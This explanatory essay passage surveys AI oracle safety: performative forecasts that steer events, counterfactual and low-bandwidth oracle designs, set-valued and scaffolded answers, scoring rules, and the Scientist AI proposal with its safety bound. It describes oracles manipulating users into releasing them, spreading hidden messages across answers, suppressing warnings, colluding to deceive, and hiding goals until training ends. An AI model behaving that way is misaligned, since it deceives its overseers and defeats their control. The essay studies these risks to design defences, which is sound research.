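An oracle could also know what people value without sharing their values. "Would the villagers object?" is a question of fact, and a universal oracle should be able to answer it even if its designers never wrote down a theory of what is good. Its owners could ask which consequences of a plan they would most regret, and that would help a great deal if they could trust the answer. They would still need the oracle to be honest. Honesty may be easier to specify than all of human values, but nobody has shown how to guarantee it in a system more capable than its judges.

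### When the reader is the danger

An oracle can work as intended and still do harm if its owner wants something terrible. Clay Farris Naff, a science and religion writer, raised this problem in the discussion under *Superintelligence 15*. He thought the problem counted against oracles and in favor of machines with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command.

An oracle could be trained to refuse harmful requests, but it often can't tell who is asking. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an oracle whose advice is available to both a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests. It proves that, for almost all games of this kind, advice that always lets the defender work out her best strategy also lets the attacker work out his. The proof assumes that the attacker has at least as much computing power as the defender and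 can solve certain standard problems, such as systems of linear equations.

A simple game illustrates the difficulty. A treasure is in one of two places, and an attacker and a defender each choose one to search. If only one player chooses correctly, that player gets the treasure's full value. Otherwise, each gets half. Without advice, each player gets half on average. Telling only the defender where the treasure is raises her average to three-quarters, because the attacker still finds it half the time and takes half its value. Telling both players brings her average back to half.

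Such an oracle can still be useful. Mattsson and colleagues also describe a game in which revealing some facts publicly and withholding others raises the defender's average from a half to three-quarters, while revealing everything gains her nothing. Another option is to screen users, as AI companies already do when they first offer some of their most capable models only to approved organizations. Screening would help the council keep its oracle's advice from someone planning to sabotage the wall, provided the saboteur couldn't pass as a council engineer.

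Mattsson and colleagues question whether an oracle could be "singular and isolated". If one group can build such a machine, others probably can too, and even perfect containment of the first would not confine the rest. They also ask why such a capable AI would not act directly in the world or try to change its containment, and cite *Thinking inside the box* for the view that isolation gives little guarantee if the AI's aims conflict with its users'. The doubt about escape applies only if the oracle has a goal that leaving would serve. Both doubts appear in their discussion, while their theorems assume that the oracle only gives advice.

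## Can an oracle be kept from steering events through its answers?

An oracle can steer events without escaping from its box or giving a false answer. Suppose a regulator asks the oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month, and publishes the forecast. If the figure is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank and the true chance of failure is 20%. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw and the true chance is 99%.

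Two forecasts come true when the regulator publishes them. Publishing 20% makes the chance 20%, and publishing 99% makes it 99%. Both are honest, but they don't get the same score. If the oracle reports $q$ and the true chance is then $p$, its expected Brier penalty is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) explain in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that the term on the left is the forecaster's error and the term on the right is the unpredictability of the event itself. Honest forecasts of 20% and 99% both have zero error, but the penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. A system rewarded for accuracy on real outcomes therefore does better by starting the panic. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but such rules guarantee honesty only if the forecast doesn't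 affect the event.

Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality, and focuses on cases where the change affects what was predicted. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), it occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can always predict social events accurately, by a suitable statistical standard, no matter how their predictions influence what happens. He also showed that these accurate predictions are often undesirable, as the 99% forecast is here.

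An oracle may also gain by exaggerating. Suppose the bank's chance of failure is 70%, and publishing a forecast moves it a quarter of the way toward the forecast. Honestly reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 80% raises the true chance to 72.5% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.205, because the event has become easier to predict. Chan (2022) proved in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that in this kind of model no strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal unless the original chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

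The errors can be large. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and calculated the highest-scoring forecast for each. These forecasts were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences).

A system trained only on past events can't improve its score by influencing them, so it might never learn to steer events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways it could end up doing so anyway. The model might search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep whichever models score best in use. A model trained on history might also start to account for its own effect on the outcome once people are using it.

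### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed two oracles to have no reason to manipulate their users, starting from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In their model, the oracle receives a question, chooses one output, and the episode ends. At least one possible output would lead people to release the oracle, and release earns the highest possible reward. The oracle is intelligent enough to find that output and, without safeguards, always chooses it. With these assumptions, they don't have to estimate how persuasive an AI could be, and a design that is safe under them should also be safe for weaker systems.

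Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. For the bank, it would work as follows.

1. The regulator asks for something that a program can measure later, such as whether the bank fails by the end of the month.
2. The oracle gives its forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. Usually, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the forecast.
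4. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, an automatic system hides the forecast from everyone. It waits to see whether the bank fails, then scores the forecast and rewards the oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding of an answer an erasure. The reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the outcome, $o$ is the answer and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The oracle maximizes this by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Suppose depositors stay calm when they see no forecast. The chance of failure is then 20%, so reporting 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16 after an erasure, and reporting 99% has a penalty of about 0.78. The oracle reports 20%. A manipulative answer gains it nothing, because by the time anyone reads the answer its reward is already fixed at zero.

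The design works only if the automatic scorer cannot be manipulated, the oracle is really optimizing for this reward, and the operators don't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle predicted that they would, it would forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and that answer could start the panic.

Each erasure also leaves the regulator without a forecast, even if the forecast was an urgent warning. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one in a hundred is erased, it would take about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. Erasing more answers would speed up training but leave fewer to read.

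Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 imaginary companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the oracle's forecast. If people did see it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict almost perfectly what each company would make if nobody saw the forecast, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For the company that would have made 6, the only forecast that would come true once published is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

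### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose its answer from a list that people write in advance, and they leave out any answer that might get it released. People read the answer it chooses and act on it. The oracle then receives a reward based on what happens, and the episode ends.

For example, the list might contain five companies, and the question might be which share price will rise most over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

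$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r(o)$ is the rank of the chosen company's performance. Choosing the best of the five earns 1, the second-best earns 0.75, and the worst earns nothing.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already proposed an oracle that answers only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so each answer carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The later design allows longer lists of possible answers but requires the oracle to maximise only the reward for its current answer. An oracle that maximised its total reward could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking answers, since even a hundred three-way answers can carry about 158 bits, enough for a short written message.

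Operators could also keep each message short by splitting a question between several oracles. Suppose they consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe only if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. Otherwise the two oracles might each supply half of a message that gets them both released.

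Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers limits what it can say, but not how much effect its answer has. In the bank example, one bit is enough to start the panic. If the regulator asks whether the bank will fail and rewards a correct answer, "no" will be right 80% of the time, but "yes" will be right 99% of the time because it starts the panic, so the oracle can expect more reward for answering "yes".

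An oracle may also have a reason to suppress a warning. Suppose the market square has a 70% chance of flooding this week, but if the oracle warns the town council, the council will put up a barrier that cuts the chance to 5%. If the council asks whether the square will flood, "yes" would be right only 5% of the time, while "no" would leave the square undefended and be right 30% of the time. A low-bandwidth oracle would therefore do better by answering "no".

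Armstrong and O'Rourke recognize this problem and advise against questions where giving an answer can turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one. Their test is whether the best answer would still be best if the oracle said nothing. The bank question fails this test, because the best answer is "no" if the oracle stays silent but "yes" if it speaks. But the people asking often won't know how an answer would change events.

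People can use low-bandwidth oracles for some questions whose answers nobody can check directly. To decide which research project to fund, for example, they can fund the oracle's choice along with another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The comparison can be entirely subjective. This is hard to do with a counterfactual oracle, because somebody would have to fund its choice without anyone reading it.

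| Question | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| How much rain will fall tomorrow? | Works well | Works well with a list of amounts |
| Will the bank fail? | Reports 20%, the chance if nobody reads the forecast | Answers "yes" and starts the panic |
| Will the square flood? | Reports 70%, the chance without a warning | Answers "no", because "yes" would prevent the flood |
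| Which project should we fund? | Hard to score if nobody reads the choice | Works if people can compare the results |
| How should we redesign the flood wall? | Needs a program that can test the design | Needs a list of safe designs |

### Heitzig's objection

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a forecast made on the assumption that nobody reads it describes a world the asker isn't in. The assumption is false once the asker reads the forecast. The objection is sound for the company in the experiment, because its investors want to know what profit it will make after the forecast comes out. It is weaker for a flood warning, because a council deciding whether to put up a barrier wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, which is close to what the counterfactual oracle predicts.

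Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence events, since people consult oracles to act on what they learn. He worries about cases where several answers would each prove accurate if given, so the oracle has to choose one. Any rule it uses to choose between such answers, for example 20% and 99%, gives it a way to steer events. He proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, fixed by a rule that leaves the oracle no choice.

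Heitzig requires the set to be self-consistent even if people believe and act on only some of its probabilities. Whichever part of the set they adopt, the resulting probability of the event must also be in the set. Each probability in the set must also result from people adopting some part of it, so that the set contains nothing unnecessary. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets both conditions.

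The procedure for finding the set starts from the case where the oracle gives no answer. In the bank example, depositors who receive no forecast stay calm, so the chance of failure is 20% and the set must contain 20%. If the regulator announces 20%, the chance is still 20%, so nothing else has to be added and the smallest self-consistent set contains only 20%. The set leaves out 99%, even though that forecast would also come true, because the procedure never reaches 99% when it starts from no forecast.

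This result depends heavily on how depositors react when the oracle gives no answer. If the regulator published a forecast every month and suddenly stopped, depositors might assume the worst and withdraw. The chance of failure with no answer would then be 99%, and the smallest set would also be 99%. Heitzig's rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but it doesn't ensure a good outcome.

Heitzig also proposes an even-handed variant, in which the set must include the no-answer probability and every forecast that would come true if given alone. For the bank, the set must contain both 20% and 99%. If depositors react to the pair as they would to one of its members, no other probabilities are needed. If the pair instead makes some of them withdraw, and the chance of failure becomes 60%, the set must include 60% as well. This variant doesn't favor the forecast nearest the no-answer probability,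 but its answers are vaguer, and publishing a set that includes 99% might frighten depositors.

The difference can be large. In Heitzig's example, a startup founder has a 40% chance of success with no forecast, but forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate if given. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%, while the even-handed set runs from 10% to 90%.

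Heitzig's method also gives an answer when no single forecast would come true. Suppose the council puts up its barrier whenever the forecast is 50% or more. Announcing 70% cuts the chance of a flood to 5%, and announcing 5% leaves it at 70%. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a self-consistent forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. That condition isn't met here because the council's reaction jumps at 50%. If the council also puts up the barrier when it hears both numbers, the smallest self-consistent set is 5% and 70%. That answer is correct but not very helpful, because the council can't learn from it that the chance of a flood depends on whether it puts up the barrier.

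The method may be hard to use in practice because the oracle has to estimate how people would react to every part of every set it considers, and ten candidate probabilities have 1,024 possible subsets. Heitzig shows that rounding the answers makes the search finite, and that under some conditions the oracle needs to consider only one number at a time. He leaves open how the oracle could learn people's reactions to sets it never announces.

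### Letting people set the rule for choosing

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep the single forecast but don't let the predictor choose it. The predictor estimates what would happen if its operators published each possible answer, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A separate scaffold then uses written rules that people can inspect to choose among the answers that would come true if published. If no answer would come true exactly, the scaffold can choose one that comes close.

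In the bank example, the predictor would report that both 20% and 99% would come true, and a rule that favors the less harmful answer would choose 20%. This rule has an advantage over Heitzig's if silence itself would cause a panic, because the scaffold could still choose 20%. But somebody must then decide what counts as harm, and the oracle's owners are openly using its forecasts to steer events. Heitzig offers his rule as a way to choose without that judgment, although he notes that the scaffold publishes one answer, whereas his method reports a set.

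### Changing how forecasts are scored

Another approach changes the score so that the oracle gains nothing by making events more predictable. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that some scoring rules keep the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if the forecast has only limited influence. But these rules have to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which would make them hard to train with. They also still favor either the highest or the lowest forecast that would come true. The result doesn't cover the bank example, because the depositors react so abruptly at 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

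Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the forecaster's error, $(q-p)^2$. This is zero for both 20% and 99%, so the oracle no longer gains by starting a panic, though it has no reason to avoid one either. Nobody knows the true chance $p$, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the error without bias if there are at least two outcomes under the same conditions. The regulator could do this for a forecast that applied to many similar banks, but not for one bank in one month.

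Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and imposing a penalty if an audit finds a false report. The forecaster then gains nothing from the outcome and does best by reporting honestly. This might work for a human expert on a salary, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI. Chan also assumes that audits are more likely to catch larger errors, so the auditors must already know something about the right answer.

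Training can also adjust the forecast to match observed outcomes without rewarding the oracle for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods lead to forecasts that come true. If the bank oracle starts by reporting a 40% chance of failure, depositors stay, the bank fails 20% of the time, and the oracle learns to report 20%. If it starts by reporting 60%, it learns to report 99%. The oracle may therefore cause a panic because of where its training happened to start, without having that as a goal.

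### Forecasts for each choice

An oracle can avoid much of the problem by giving a separate forecast for each way people might respond. It could report that the bank has a 20% chance of failing if depositors stay and a 99% chance if they withdraw. Both numbers remain correct whatever the depositors do. For the council, "70% without the barrier and 5% with it" is also much more useful than Heitzig's set. Boeken and colleagues proved that correct forecasts of this kind always exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it specifies.

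Scoring these forecasts creates a new incentive to lie, because only the response that people actually choose can be tested. Suppose the council has two flood plans and wants the one more likely to keep the square dry. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and Plan B has a 25% chance. If the oracle is honest, the council chooses Plan A and the oracle's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it claims that Plan A has only a 20% chance, the council chooses Plan B and the penalty falls to about 0.19. Nobody ever tests the false claim about Plan A. (The probabilities come from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved that no scoring rule of the usual kind solves this problem for a single forecaster.)

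The council could instead reward the oracle according to how well the chosen plan turns out. Honest forecasts would then earn the highest expected reward, but the council would have to put a value on every outcome, and the oracle's reward would depend on which outcome occurs. The council could also choose a plan at random some of the time, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but it would then occasionally have to carry out plans that everyone expects to fail.

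Hudson's solution is to have two predictors compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, and the council believes the more optimistic forecast for each plan. If one predictor reports that Plan A has a 20% chance while the other correctly reports 50%, the council still chooses Plan A. The first predictor's expected penalty is 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the first loses by 0.09. Neither predictor gains by steering the council toward a more predictable plan, because the other's forecasts become more accurate too. Hudson proved that the council always chooses the best plan under these rules, and that no symmetric scoring rule without this kind of competition can guarantee it.

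Hudson also tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition became more accurate about whichever action the user chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results soon stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. Competition also removed manipulation a model had already learned, faster than training that merely stopped rewarding it.

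The theorem assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities, whereas real predictors would have different information and make different mistakes. In the experiments, two somewhat different predictions from the same model still worked well, but Hudson didn't test the method on real-world data. Competition also affects only what the predictors gain from their scores. If both had another goal that favored Plan B, they could accept a tie and give the same false forecast for Plan A so that the council would choose Plan B.

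## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in its answers?

Scoring rules can remove a predictor's reason to steer events for the sake of its score, but they don't remove any other goal it has acquired. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces unwanted goals to two stages of ordinary training. A language model first learns to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then favors whatever behavior earns reward, including flattery if raters like it. Staying in operation and gaining control would help with almost any goal, so a system may start doing both even though nobody asked it to.

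Scientist AI is a proposal by Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, for an oracle that never acquires such goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced it in 2025 as a world model that generates theories to explain data, plus a program that uses those theories to answer questions. Its proposed uses are helping scientists, checking what AI agents are about to do, and helping people build more capable AI safely. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal the same year to develop it.

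LawZero's researchers divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions available to a system), as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* (2026). They want a highly intelligent system with few affordances and no goals. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes their approach as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" Later in 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument that training could produce such a predictor.

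### Separating claims from facts

Training begins with a step called contextualization, which rewrites the data. The statement "the flood wall was strengthened in 1998" becomes a record that a named source made this claim on a certain date. The record is true even if the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results go into the data as plain facts, and the predictor has to infer the rest.

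Its target is the posterior, the probabilities that remain after Bayes' rule has updated prior beliefs on the evidence:

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ records. Suppose the prior probability that the council strengthened the wall is 50%. Its annual report would claim so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, because councils like to report progress. The claim therefore raises the probability to

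$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

A newspaper then prints the same claim. Suppose its reporter checked independently, and had an 80% chance of printing the claim if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false. The probability that the claim is true then rises from 75% to 92%. If the reporter just copied the annual report, it stays at 75%. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would learn to repeat the claims, whereas Scientist AI should mainly learn about the people making them.

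This works only if the predictor learns that "the wall was strengthened" is about the wall rather than what people say about it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the predictor to consider "x is true" as a possible explanation during training whenever someone claims x. They expect it to favor the factual reading because a single fact about the wall can explain a report, an invoice and an engineer's measurements. This is plausible for walls but less certain for politics, where nearly all the data are claims. They treat this expectation as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated.

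Some sentences are not factual claims. The paper treats "Red is the best color" as a record of somebody's preference, and would probably treat "We should spend the money on the wall" the same way, so it offers no guarantee about what the council ought to do.

Contextualization is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list its requirements but give no complete algorithm. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is far too large for people to convert, so a program would have to do it, probably using a language model. If the program mislabeled an estimate as a measurement, the estimate would enter the data as a fact.

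### From a question to a released answer

Given a context $x$ and a statement $y$, the predictor returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. It can do this directly or use a second trained model, the Explainer, which generates intermediate statements that might matter. Suppose the council asks whether its wall would survive a flood like the one in 1950. The Explainer generates "Water is seeping under the wall", and the predictor gives this a probability of 20%. It also estimates that the wall has a 50% chance of surviving with seepage and 95% without. The combined answer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86. A real system would average over several sets of statements, and the council could read the statements.

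Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Explainer doesn't have to be neutral, because the predictor judges whatever it proposes. This is reasonable up to a point, since the Explainer's training is supposed to reward explanations that improve predictions, not ones that win approval. That should make it less likely to learn to fool the predictor, as models trained against a judge often do. But a bad Explainer could still do harm by leaving something out. If it never mentioned seepage, an imperfect predictor might overlook it too and answer 95%.

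A scaffold then decides what to do with the answer. It uses the predictor as a guardrail, comparing the chance of a specified harm if it releases the answer with the chance if it stays silent. The comparison is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Suppose a stranger asks how the locks on the flood gates work, and answering would raise the chance of sabotage from 1% to 3%. The increase is

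$$\ln\frac{0.03}{0.97} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 1.12$$

With a threshold of 0.69, a doubling of the odds, the scaffold would withhold the answer. Under this rule, silence counts as the safe choice, but people could die if a flood warning were withheld. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### What the design does about the three demands

Scientist AI gets its world state from contextualized text, and the scaffold can fetch more documents if it first converts them to that form. Because the predictor should learn only from contextualized data, Bengio and colleagues would train it from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model, the most expensive part of what AI companies have already built. The researchers claim that the same data, computing power and type of network would match a language model's predictive ability, but they have not tested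 this.

The design meets the need for a reward signal in a more original way. The training score measures how far the predictor is from the posterior, and it reaches zero only when the two agree on every question, so no rater has to know whether the wall was strengthened, and the predictor gains nothing by flattering a rater. But nobody can calculate the posterior for a model of the whole world, so trainers need a score that they can compute without knowing the right answers and that is still lowest at the posterior. The 2025 proposal points to existing research on such scores, while the 2026 paper states the requirement without choosing a score.

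The predictor relies on the Explainer and the scaffold for search and reasoning. The scaffold can run searches and other tools, and any trained component that chooses them must be rewarded for better predictions, not for effects on the world. Most of the choices that make an oracle resemble an agent therefore happen outside the predictor, but developers still have to make the scaffold safe. The system also has no goal of resolving its own uncertainty. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, it averages their predictions and leaves it to people to run an experiment.

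### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if nothing in it depends on what happens after people use the predictor's answers. The trainers fix the dataset in advance, score the predictor on that data, and use the same data to choose which saved version to keep. They cannot, for example, publish a month of bank forecasts and keep the version whose forecasts came true, because those forecasts could have come true by starting panics.

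The predictor still learns to estimate what would happen if its operators published a given answer, though Fornasiere and colleagues say that making these estimates accurate remains an open problem. If the effects of a published forecast later become known, trainers can add them to a new predictor's training data as ordinary records.

The rule has to apply to people as well as programs. If LawZero dropped a design because its forecasts upset customers and kept one whose forecasts pleased them, it would be selecting predictors by the consequences of their forecasts. The paper's definition rules this out, but an organization that sells forecasts would find it hard to comply.

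The paper also expresses the idea mathematically, using symmetry. Suppose a marker on a line moves one step left or right each turn, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Apart from that influence, any path is as likely as its mirror image. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike, so if its forecasts push the marker right at position −3, they must push it left equally hard at position 3. The symmetry therefore rules out a predictor that steers the marker toward 5, because it would push the marker right from both −3 and 3.

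But a predictor that steered the marker toward 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since an untrained network makes lopsided errors. They also say the symmetry would be difficult to verify by observing a system's behavior.

### The safety bound

Training that never rewards steering could still produce a predictor that steers, by accident. To limit the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues start from a harmful event that people specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They then group predictors by loss, the training score that measures distance from the posterior, and prove that

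$$\Pr(\text{training gives a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share at any level. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous at any level, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 10,000.

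These inputs are illustrative. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, but it measures neither and says that neither can be computed directly in practice. If training could raise the share a million-fold, the bound would be 1 and therefore uninformative.

After training, the share of dangerous predictors at each level of loss is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall chance of getting a dangerous predictor is an average of those shares, so it has the same upper bound. The proof is short, but showing that the two quantities are small is hard.

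The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the guardrail supervising a mental-health chatbot might have to wrongly approve 10,000 critical replies, 100 to each of 100 users, for the chatbot to harm those users. If 1% of predictors would make any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

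Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for a neural network, because one fault can cause thousands of mistakes. If one predictor in a thousand failed to recognize flattery as harmful, and that alone led it to approve all 10,000 replies, the share would be at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues accept in the appendix that their more detailed estimate can fail if many predictors with the same loss share the same kind of harmful error.

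Experiments could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors at similar levels of loss, but failing to find any would not prove it. Sampling is also difficult because $R_{\text{shell}}$ refers to networks with random settings, and almost none of those predict well. Nobody could find enough good predictors among them to estimate what share is dangerous.

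A simpler result does not require $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it eventually becomes about as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses similar reasoning to argue that more computing power should make Scientist AI safer. This result does not rule out a dangerous predictor appearing partway through training.

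The simpler result also assumes that the posterior would be safe behind its guardrail, which isn't guaranteed even if the guardrail approves every answer. Suppose it approves 100 answers that each raise the odds of sabotage by 5%. If the increases compound, the odds rise about 131-fold, and a 1% chance becomes 57%. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check the total effect separately.

### Hidden goals, hidden knowledge and impossible sums

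A predictor might develop an inner goal that its training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that it could pursue a harmful goal only by making coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare, and that nothing in training directly favors those errors.

The reply is weakest if goals tend to accompany something that training favors. A predictor needs to understand planning to forecast what people will do, and the mechanisms it learns for this might also make it more likely to make plans of its own. Training would then raise the share of dangerous predictors without rewarding harm. Steven Byrnes's argument that finding new ideas takes trial and error suggests one way this could happen in the Explainer. The paper allows for accidental links of this kind within $C_{\text{bad}}$, and suggests testing whether features that training responds to can distinguish dangerous predictors from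 others with the same loss. The test would be useful because such a link is probably the main way the safety argument could fail.

Bengio and colleagues respond to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge by arguing that users can ask about facts directly, and that the Explainer must state its reasoning in claims whose probabilities have to fit together. If the predictor answered that the wall was sound while giving a high probability to a deep crack, the inconsistency would raise its loss. This helps with knowledge the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might also hold beliefs it never expresses, and they rely on the safety bound to make dangerous uses of those beliefs unlikely.

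Exact posteriors are usually impossible to compute, so any real predictor will be an approximation. The paper argues that a poor approximation doesn't give the predictor a reason to steer events, and that the predictor can express more uncertainty or decline to answer. The point about incentives is right, but the paper's accuracy results apply only in the limit of enough data and computing power. It leaves to future work how large the error would be with realistic amounts of both. An oracle that declined most hard questions might be safe but not very useful.

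### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden aims. It doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, so the theorem doesn't apply to a flood that happens because the council's records omitted a crack and the oracle called the wall sound. It also doesn't cover a saboteur who uses correct answers, data that somebody has selected to mislead the predictor, or interactions between several predictors.

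To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents behave. For example, they would forbid asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Applied literally, the rule would also block "Will the residents tolerate the building work?", so the public version would be far from a universal oracle.

The argument also excludes agents that people build on top of the predictor. This is a large exclusion, because the paper's own claim about predictive ability implies that a good enough predictor could estimate which word a person would write next. A short program could use those estimates to write text one word at a time. This would recreate an ordinary language model, including the imitation of human goals that Bengio wants to avoid, so the whole system might have a stake in its answers even if the predictor had none.

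### Criticism and progress by late 2026

Worden, commenting on the 2025 proposal, noted that it didn't define the scope of its world model. The 2026 paper largely resolves this by covering any statement in ordinary language that is either true or false, including statements about people's intentions. Worden also doubted that anyone could certify a neural network, and a bound with unmeasured inputs would not remove that doubt. He would build the guardrail's world model from symbolic AI or conventional software instead. But nobody has shown how to write such software for questions on every subject, so his standard may rule out a universal oracle.

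As of late 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published results from a working Scientist AI. The experimental paper on its research page tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers blanked out some of the models' internal numbers, or added random noise to them, while the models processed one sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers use similar disturbances during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. A model with a hidden goal could then behave well until training ended.

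LawZero has money and computing power to continue. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Canada and Germany have also committed up to $300 million between them, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which would first serve as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

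Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment that could be run sooner, which is to train an existing language model further on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective. The model would already have learned to imitate people, so it wouldn't meet the conditions of the safety argument. But the experiment could still show whether separating claims from facts makes a model's answers more accurate.

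## Would a capable oracle be left as an oracle?

Even a capable and safe oracle might not stay an oracle for long. Suppose a town council's oracle has given good advice about the flood gates for five years. The engineer still gets up at three in the morning to read the advice and open the gates, and she has never disagreed with it. Sooner or later somebody will suggest connecting the oracle to the gates so that it can open them itself.

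A system administrator, commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), described routinely turning ordinary question-answering software into agents. The administrator starts with a program that answers a question and, once its answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression".

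### Karnofsky's map software

In the post, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI doesn't need to take the last step. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization, which worked on theory for AI systems that could act in the world without doing harm. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called tool AI.

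Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone.

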